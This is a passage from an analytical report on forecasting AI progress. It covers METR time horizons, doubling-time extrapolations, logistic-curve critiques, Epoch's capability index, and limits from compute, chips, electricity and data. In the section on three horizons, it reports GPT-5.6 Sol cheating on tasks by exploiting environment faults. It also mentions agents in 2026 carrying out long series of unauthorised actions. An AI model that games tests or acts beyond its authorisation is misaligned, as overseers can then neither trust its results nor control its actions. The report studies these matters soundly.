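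The new curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the straight line did. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's general ability without converting it into minutes, the estimates tracked METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's numbers seem to rank systems well, but a forecaster should be careful about treating every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress. Nobody knows whether the line stays straight for tasks of a week or a month, since the data end at about 30 hours.

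### Too few long tasks

Leading systems can now do most of what METR can test. Its collection has no task that would take a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 that would take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest, as it did for 29% of the whole collection.

Such estimates of task length are rough. Barry calculates that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. Overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest, so the errors at the top of the range do not fully cancel out. Barry thinks that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though he is very unsure how large the effect is.

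With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on those that METR had kept private, mainly because it did extremely well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the small number of tasks explains the difference. *How to game the METR plot* raised the same concern about 2025's leading models, whose horizons were between one and four hours. The original collection had only 14 tasks in that range, all on published topics that a company could prepare for.

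In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon from 289 to 320 minutes and narrowed the 95% confidence interval from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. The new tasks changed other models' horizons more, raising GPT-5's by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR noted that the tasks behind its original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build more tasks as capabilities advanced. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

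### Three horizons for one model

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and obtained three very different time horizons from one set of runs, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffolding.

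| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for deciding whether an agent did its job. But it can understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the same runs as successes gives credit for a different skill. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

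METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. Anyone who plots 11.3 hours on a chart without mentioning the other two figures is choosing one way to count cheating, and that choice changes the estimate more than many months of progress normally would.

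Outside such tests, agents in 2026 also carried out long series of unauthorised actions. The ability to keep working towards a result is therefore separate from the tendency to stay within instructions, and a time horizon measures only the ability.

### Agents in messier work

In METR's tasks, an agent gets complete instructions, works without interruption and faces a fixed test at the end. Several projects have tried agents in conditions closer to ordinary work.

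In Project Vend, the vending-machine trial that AISI cited, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model could find suppliers and answer customers, but employees talked it into discounts, it sold some goods below cost, and the shop lost money. Newer models with better tools later ran the business at a profit much of the time, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. The first trial was therefore a poor guide to what agents would do within the year, though it was good evidence about that model and its tools.

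AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives several agents a computer each, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. Its first agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, with some help from people watching. This was a real achievement, but no scorer can determine how much of it was due to the agents or how much a person would have raised in the same time.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, comes closer to a controlled test. It contains 240 projects that freelancers were paid to do, including animations and architectural drawings, and half took them more than 11 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent at release succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. METR's curve for GPT-5 implies that it would complete roughly a fifth of 11-hour *software* tasks, so the length of the projects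 alone does not explain the low score. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 2.5% is not a good estimate of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. These are the agents' own running times in a simulation, so they do not give a time horizon. Even by OpenAI's own figures, its best model at launch fell well short of a perfect score on routine computer work, within weeks of solving open problems in mathematics.

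### Why the results differ

The kind of work explains part of the gap. Kwa reports that METR applied its method to other fields and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks on a visual computer interface than for software tasks, partly because the models misread what was on the screen. He also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These comparisons used models from 2025, and Astra's OSWorld score suggests that the gap in computer use has since narrowed. A single horizon for "AI" would still hide large differences between fields.

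Human time is also a worse guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa says he does not know why it did not correlate with success. When hours do not predict success, researchers can still fit a curve and calculate a time horizon, but it means very little.

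METR's human testers, like the agents they are compared with, start without the context a professional usually has, such as knowledge of the code, the client and what went wrong last time. An agent that matches these testers over eight hours may therefore not match an established employee. Real projects also involve other people, who change their minds, give incomplete instructions or, as in Anthropic's shop, try to get a discount, but none of METR's original tasks required a conversation with a person.

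Automatic tests also miss faults that a client would notice. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to use. Developers train models on similar tests, so models are likely to do somewhat better on METR's tasks than on work without such tests.

METR has begun to test this kind of work directly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of results. Its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes much longer tasks than before and some that depend on judgement. In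 one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's staff are well qualified to judge a test design, but the score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many human-designed tests they would have found useful.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI advances their work mainly as an assistant and less through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check much of this.

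In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI show far shorter time horizons on real work than METR's chart would suggest, and that the difference is growing. These data come from work that is messier than a benchmark, but they are biased because employees choose what to give an agent. As agents improve, people tend to hand over harder and vaguer jobs, so the success rate in daily use could stay flat while ability rises. To separate this effect from a real shortfall in ability, a company would have to keep a fixed sample of real assignments, including ones that employees had not thought worth delegating, and give it to each new model.

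## Extrapolating a measured trend

A biased measure can still show how fast something grows, as long as the bias stays constant. If METR's tasks made every system's time horizon look five times too long, the doubling time would still be right, because the factor of five cancels out when we compare years. Naam claims that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. This is a serious objection to forecasts, because a growing gap would make the trend too steep.

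To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure that can keep rising, a period of data and a shape for the curve. They also have to state how far off the projection could be and, if possible, test the method on results left out of the fit. The choice of period alone can change a two-year projection by a factor of 20, and the choice of shape can change it by more.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

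In late 2023, the best models that AISI tested completed less than 5% of its software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40%. Like most benchmark scores, this success rate has a ceiling, so it will saturate if models keep improving.

Time horizons have no built-in maximum, since a task could take a week, a year or longer. AISI applied METR's method to its own cybersecurity tests and found that the length of task models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In practice, horizons can only be measured up to the length of the available test tasks, so anyone who projects a horizon of 2,000 hours is assuming that much longer tasks will get harder for AI at the same rate as the ones METR has tried.

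### Three periods, three doubling times

METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log2(h) = c + d/T

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date in days, c is a constant and T is the doubling time. The estimate of T depends heavily on where the data begin. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days using the whole series since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024.

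Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every T days, the projected horizon on 31 December 2027, 694 days later, is 12 × 2^(694/T) hours.

| Data since | Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2027 | Projected horizon | Date it reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.5 | 140 hours | February 2028 |
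| 2023 | 131 days | 5.3 | 470 hours | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 7.8 | 2,700 hours | January 2027 |

The lowest projection is about three and a half weeks of full-time work and the highest is about 16 months, a twentyfold difference that comes entirely from the choice of period. The dates in the last column differ by only 13 months. Small differences in growth rate compound, so a trend can give a useful range of dates for reaching a nearby threshold even when its range of levels for a distant date is almost useless. When possible, a forecaster should ask when systems will reach a given threshold instead of how capable they will be in two years.

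Each period has reasonable arguments in its favor. Developers train the reasoning models released since 2024 differently from earlier models, so older data may describe a process that has ended. But a short period contains few record-setting models, and one or two unusual ones can change the slope of the trend line. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

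### How far off the projection could be

An error in the starting point changes every later projection by the same factor. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was half the estimate, every later projection is also halved, and each threshold arrives one doubling time later, which is three months at the fastest rate in the table and six and a half at the slowest. An error in the growth rate has a larger effect on projections further ahead. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time turns the middle projection of 470 hours into a range from 240 to about 1,080.

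The starting point was very uncertain in this case. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact.

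The estimates for record-setting models also tend to be too high, because an error in that direction helps a model set a record. A projection that starts from the latest record carries that error forward. It is safer to start from the fitted line, although the line will lag behind if progress has sped up.

METR's choice of tasks also affects the slope. On the older collection of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would give about 220 hours at the end of 2027 instead of 470. The period and most of the models were the same, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time for the whole series stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

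By comparison, a mistake in the calculation had little effect on the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical setting that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% fall is about a third of one doubling, so over a period with six or more doublings, it lengthens the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

### Testing the trend on later models

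We can test the choice of period by going back to early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February, had a horizon of about one hour. In March, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave a long-run doubling time of about seven months and noted that it may have shortened to about four months since 2024.

Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A forecaster using METR's 196-day doubling time would have projected a horizon of 3.4 hours for that date, and one using a four-month doubling time would have projected 7.1 hours. METR estimated the horizon at 12 hours, or a little over 7 on the tasks it had kept private. The 196-day projection fell below even the bottom of METR's interval, 5 hours. The four-month doubling time did better in this test, though a forecaster who relied on it in March 2025 would have been extrapolating from very few models.

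METR's November 2026 results, on a newer set of longer tasks, give some support to the faster rates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months (110 days). Astra came out 210 days after Opus 4.6. The table's doubling times would have given Astra a horizon of about 25, 37 or 62 hours, so a 40-hour week is closest to the middle projection.

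This is a loose test, because "about a working week" is a rounded, second-hand figure and Opus 4.6 might score differently on the new tasks. If we start again from 40 hours in September 2026 and double every 110 days, we get about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work, at the end of 2027. That is well inside the original range.

Naam uses a different test, based on work inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. At a doubling time of 110 days, task length would double only about once in four months, so a modest change in the assignments employees gave the systems could hide that growth. The same result over a year or more would be much harder to dismiss.

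### Exponential or S-shaped

All the projections so far assume exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same. METR used data from models released up to March 2025 to compare an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than either.

Growth can be faster than exponential without following that curve. Suppose the next doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 890 days in total, so the horizon, starting from Opus 4.6, would become infinite in July 2028. A system that matched skilled people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the result isn't absurd. But the date depends heavily on the assumed 10%, which a few years of noisy measurements cannot establish.

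Growth could also slow down. A logistic, or S-shaped, curve has the formula

h(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, m is the date of the midpoint and r is the early growth rate. Well before the midpoint the curve looks exponential. After it, each month adds less than the one before.

METR rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The midpoint of their curve, after which progress slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

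The logistic curve also had a much lower mean squared error, 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve to horizons in minutes and measured the error in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. In squared minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, counts about 1,000 times as much as a 10% error on the original GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. A curve that fits the last few models closely will therefore have a lower error by that measure, however badly it fits the earlier ones. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts about the same for every model.

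METR's own evidence of fit doesn't establish that the growth rate is constant either. Its line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but when horizons range from seconds to hours, almost any steadily rising line will account for most of the variation. The same data are compatible with growth since 2024 that is more than twice as fast as the long-run average.

### The ceiling of the fitted curve

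The logistic curve of Ge and colleagues levels off at K, which is twice its height at the midpoint. At the midpoint, t equals m, so the formula reduces to h = K/2.

The midpoint, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of o3 in April and Grok 4 in July. The older METR data that Ge and colleagues used gave these models time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The fitted curve is typically off by only about five minutes (the square root of 27), so it must pass close to these values. The curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, or roughly 190 to 220 minutes, which is less than four hours.

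The curve failed as a forecast within months. On 20 February 2026, 11 days after the date on the paper, METR published a 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, more than three times this ceiling. Part of the difference could come from METR's new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But raising the ceiling by 55% as well brings it to only about 5.6 hours, just inside the wide interval for Opus 4.6, whose lower end was 5 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours.

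Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They were right about the fragility. At the start of 2026, two simple curves both fit the published time horizons closely, but one implied a horizon of less than four hours at the end of 2027 and the other implied at least 140 hours. One proposed ceiling was wrong, but that doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

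### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)). If we raise the ceiling K tenfold and delay the midpoint m by the time the exponential takes to grow tenfold, the early part of the curve hardly changes. We can therefore estimate the growth rate r from early data, but not how much growth is still to come.

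To see how late the difference appears, let x be the horizon that the pure exponential gives at some date. The logistic curve gives x/(1 + x/K) at the same date.

| Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 10 hours | 9.1 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 100 hours | 50 hours | 91 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 91 hours | 500 hours |

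When the exponential reaches 10 hours, the lower ceiling has reduced the horizon by only 9%. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, a model near that level, spanned a factor of 13. Even at its midpoint, the logistic curve is still half as high as the exponential. If measurements can easily be wrong by a factor of two, forecasters are unlikely to notice a ceiling until systems have come about halfway to it.

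METR makes the same argument against fitting a logistic curve, because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. But the argument also weakens METR's case for the exponential. If a ceiling can't be detected until systems are halfway to it, the lack of a slowdown so far doesn't rule out a ceiling only two or three times the latest measurement. Evidence for or against such a ceiling has to come from what researchers know about the causes of growth rather than from the measurements themselves.

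### How several S-curves can look exponential

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which splits a system's ability into two parts:

horizon = g × base × (1 + k × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model gains from pretraining and ordinary post-training, and "reasoning" is what it gains from training to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and g and k are constants. The reasoning term applies only to models with that training. In the fitted version, the base curve passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026.

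A succession of S-curves can produce steady exponential growth because their gains multiply. Suppose a new training method raises horizons tenfold over two years and then yields no further gains. If a second such method follows immediately, and then a third, horizons grow a thousandfold in six years. On a logarithmic chart, the three overlapping S-curves form a nearly straight line, but nobody could tell from that line whether a fourth method was coming.

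Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case. They multiply k logistic curves, with midpoints spaced α apart on a time scale x. Before the first midpoint, the product grows as e^(kx), and after the last it levels off. In between, it is approximately

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

The growth rate in that middle stretch (the slope of the logarithm) is k − x/α, which falls steadily as successive components mature. Doubling times should therefore lengthen, but METR's have shortened in recent years. The fitted two-part model avoids this problem because reasoning contributes nothing before the first reasoning models and can then speed up growth.

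The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so we can begin to test it. A logistic component less than doubles after its midpoint. Both components had passed their midpoints by June 2026, so the model allows less than a fourfold total increase after that. If we start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and double every 196 days, the horizon in June is about six hours, which puts the ceiling below 24 hours. A horizon of about a working week in the autumn would exceed that ceiling, though METR had changed its tasks by then. Newsroom America reports that in November METR found no end to the exponential trend, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

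Ge and colleagues expect a plateau only if no new breakthrough comes along, so a defender of their model could explain continued growth by saying that one did. To keep the claim testable, its supporters would need to specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough comparable in scale to reasoning. Otherwise they could describe any continued growth as another S-curve after the fact.

### An index that rises in a straight line

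Epoch AI avoids the ceiling on ordinary benchmarks by joining many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of a model on a benchmark follows

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a reflects how quickly scores rise with capability on that benchmark. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Many models have taken several benchmarks, and these overlaps link the scales. A model that scores well on an old, easy test and poorly on a new, hard one helps to show how much harder the new one is, even if no early model ever took it.

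Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The method doesn't use release dates, yet the best models' scores rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

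The same AI progress can be linear when measured on this index and exponential when measured in time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is approximately e^(3.69C − 4.58), a formula that accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. The horizon therefore doubles with each rise of about 0.19 units on the index. A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, doubling it about every four months. We can't tell from either description how useful the next increase will be.

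The conversion also magnifies errors. The confidence interval for the yearly rise reaches only about 20% either side of the estimate. But Ho and colleagues extended the line three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The researchers tested the method by fitting the line to data up to September 2024 and comparing it with the following year's results. The line was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived right at the cutoff. They had deliberately chosen the hardest cutoff to forecast from.

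The trend in Epoch AI's published index, which uses a different scale, has since passed an easier test. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so this rate implied a score of about 166 for the best model in early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. A straight line drawn from GPT-5's score, ignoring all arguments about imminent plateaus or explosions, would therefore have been off by about one point after a year.

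### Detecting an acceleration

A straight-line fit may hide a change in slope. When Ho and colleagues allowed one change, the best fit put it in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration. They also ran their detector on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so the change in slope is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. METR's horizons show a similar change in 2024, which makes it more credible, but the two series share many models, so a group that happened to score well by chance would affect both.

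A stronger claim of acceleration concerns a single company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On a straight-line index, that nearly halves the horizon's doubling time. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

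Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed while the published index stayed on its old line. One reason for the difference is that METR's analysis included models Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself) that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, without making the overall frontier advance any faster.

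Outside forecasters mostly see public models, and only some time after they are trained. If the delay between training and release stays constant, it shifts the trend by a few months but doesn't change the slope. If companies begin to hold back their best models for longer, the public trend will look slower than the real one.

### The trend in cyber tasks

AISI measured a separate trend using cybersecurity tests. Its first estimate, based on models up to late 2025, was that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Task length here means experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so progress was probably faster. It also warned against reading the report as a forecast.

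AISI revised its assessment in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) after newer models performed above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. It also calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months, so the faster pace also appeared outside AISI's own tests.

The revision matters in practice because a horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold in two years, while one that doubles every 4.2 months grows more than fiftyfold. A security agency that had used AISI's upper bound as its central estimate would have prepared for much less capable systems than it was likely to face. An agency that dropped the old figure and planned only for fiftyfold growth would also be relying too heavily on one estimate, because the newer rate is based on an even shorter period. It would do better to plan for both rates and decide in advance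 which results in the next round of tests would make it abandon one of them.

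## Checking whether the drivers of progress will last

An agency that plans for two growth rates will want to know which of them developers can keep up. That depends on what goes into making AI systems. Ho and colleagues separate the main inputs with a simple formula, in which C is a system's capability on their scale and F is its training compute in FLOP:

C = k·ln(F) + b

The constant k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms, which improves over time. Because the formula uses the logarithm of compute, compute must grow by the same factor every year to add the same amount to C each year. If developers kept using the same amount of compute, however large, only better algorithms would raise C.

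Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over slightly different periods, training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. The product of these two rates is 5.2, so spending and better chips account for essentially all of the growth. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would provide about a quarter of the yearly gain from compute.

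The recent part of this trend is the least certain because companies no longer publish how much compute they use. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### The case for growth to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that training compute will probably keep growing by a factor of four to five each year, and that the largest models of 2030 will take about 10^29 FLOP to train. It assumes that a long trend continues unless there is a clear obstacle. It considers investment, chips, electricity and data, and finds that each could grow enough to sustain the trend, though investment is the most uncertain. Google DeepMind, which commissioned the report, benefits if investors believe this conclusion, but the report gives its figures, so outsiders can check them.

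Training compute could reach the 2030 total even if it grew more slowly than the trend. The total is 200 times the compute of Grok 4, so growth of about 2.6 times a year would reach it by the end of 2030. A forecaster could therefore be right about the size of the largest model in 2030 but wrong about the trend.

More compute also has to keep producing better models. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, discusses GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model in 2025. Users did not prefer it to an updated version of GPT-4o, which was probably much smaller, although GPT-4.5 did substantially better on a range of benchmarks. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's more recent Mythos was well ahead of the trend, and the leading explanation is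 a much larger pretraining run. This is indirect evidence for continued returns to scale.

### Chips

Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This can continue for a while because a single leading run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. *AI in 2030* projects that total installed capacity will grow 2.3 times a year. If it does, and training runs grow 4.5 times a year, one run would need every AI chip in the world after about five and a half years.

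The same arithmetic applies to companies. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of that stock and keep growing at those relative rates, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. He calls his estimates tentative, but the companies would reach this limit even if their exact shares were somewhat different.

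Growth in AI chip production has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. AI chips have also been taking factory capacity from other products, mainly mobile phones. According to 80,000 Hours, they now use around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, so that share can double only once more.

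Further growth would then require new factories, and these need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. On one pessimistic estimate, ASML could support only 20% growth in chip production each year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.6 each year. High prices could loosen this limit. TSMC has invested $150 billion over the past five years, which is little compared with what its customers now spend on data centres.

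Leading training runs have also become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Beyond about nine months, it makes more sense to start later with better chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from five times a year to about 3.6, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. This may already have happened, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that runs have settled at around two months.

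### Electricity and construction

Hobbs and colleagues expect electricity to be the first physical limit on training runs, slowing their growth from around 2030. Limits on chips and data could follow at about the same time or slightly later. If the current trend continues, a training run around 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts. All data centres in the United States use about 20 gigawatts, and the whole country uses 477 on average. The country could generate the power, but a single local grid would struggle to supply it, so developers would probably have to spread a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

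The OECD paper takes these estimates from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other. The estimates are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the chips available to a single training run in 2030 corresponds to anywhere from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models, so developers can afford to pay two or three times the normal price for it. They have less control over construction time. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the largest sites of 2028 must already be under way, which makes the near future fairly easy to predict.

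Known data centres and plans suggest that growth in the size of the largest sites will slow. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The capacity of the largest known site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, it would reach about 6 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion site should have only 3.7 million by then. However, an undisclosed site could be larger, and companies can link several sites.

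Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason investors may slow down before they run out of money. Larger projects take longer to deliver a product. When a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and its returns are uncertain, investors are likely to build one stage, see what it earns and then decide on the next.

### Data

The datasets used to train language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, much faster than people produce new text. *AI in 2030* estimates that the stock of public human text is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, and says developers could exhaust it before 2027.

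*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that the shortage of training data will be worse than people usually assume. Many models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The older rule was about 20 training tokens per weight, but the post suggests that 240 per active weight may be best for such models. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, using the usual estimate of compute as six times active weights times tokens. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. A run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 2,000 trillion, or more than eight passes through the archive. The post cites evidence that about five passes do little harm.

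Developers can also train on images, audio and video, which would add a great deal of data, though it is unclear how much they improve reasoning or writing. Models can also generate their own training data by attempting problems and keeping the attempts that pass a check. According to one estimate in *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. The data shortage will therefore be mildest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

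### The limited room for reasoning training

When developers began training models to reason, they used only a small part of their compute for it, so they could increase that part much faster than their total compute. OpenAI claimed a tenfold increase in reasoning training compute between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart.

Reasoning training cannot take up more than 100% of training compute, so it can outgrow the total only for a limited time. Suppose it starts at 1% and total training compute grows fourfold a year. If reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months, it reaches the total in ten months. If it grows tenfold a year, it takes five years. Hobbs and colleagues estimated that reasoning training could reach this limit in 2026, after which its compute would grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Their estimate was roughly right, as 80,000 Hours reported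 by October 2026 that reinforcement learning took up most of training compute.

This is a reason to be cautious about the fastest doubling times in the previous section. They come from years when developers could increase the most productive kind of training at a rate they can't sustain. Time horizons may keep growing as fast, but only if something else compensates for the slower growth in that training.

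### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Hobbs and colleagues cite research that found the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Ho and colleagues measured capability on benchmarks instead. Their central estimate was a gain of six times a year, with a range from no gain to 50 times.

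Ho and colleagues calculate the efficiency gain by dividing the yearly rise in b by k and taking the exponential. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but were trained with the same data and methods, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute.

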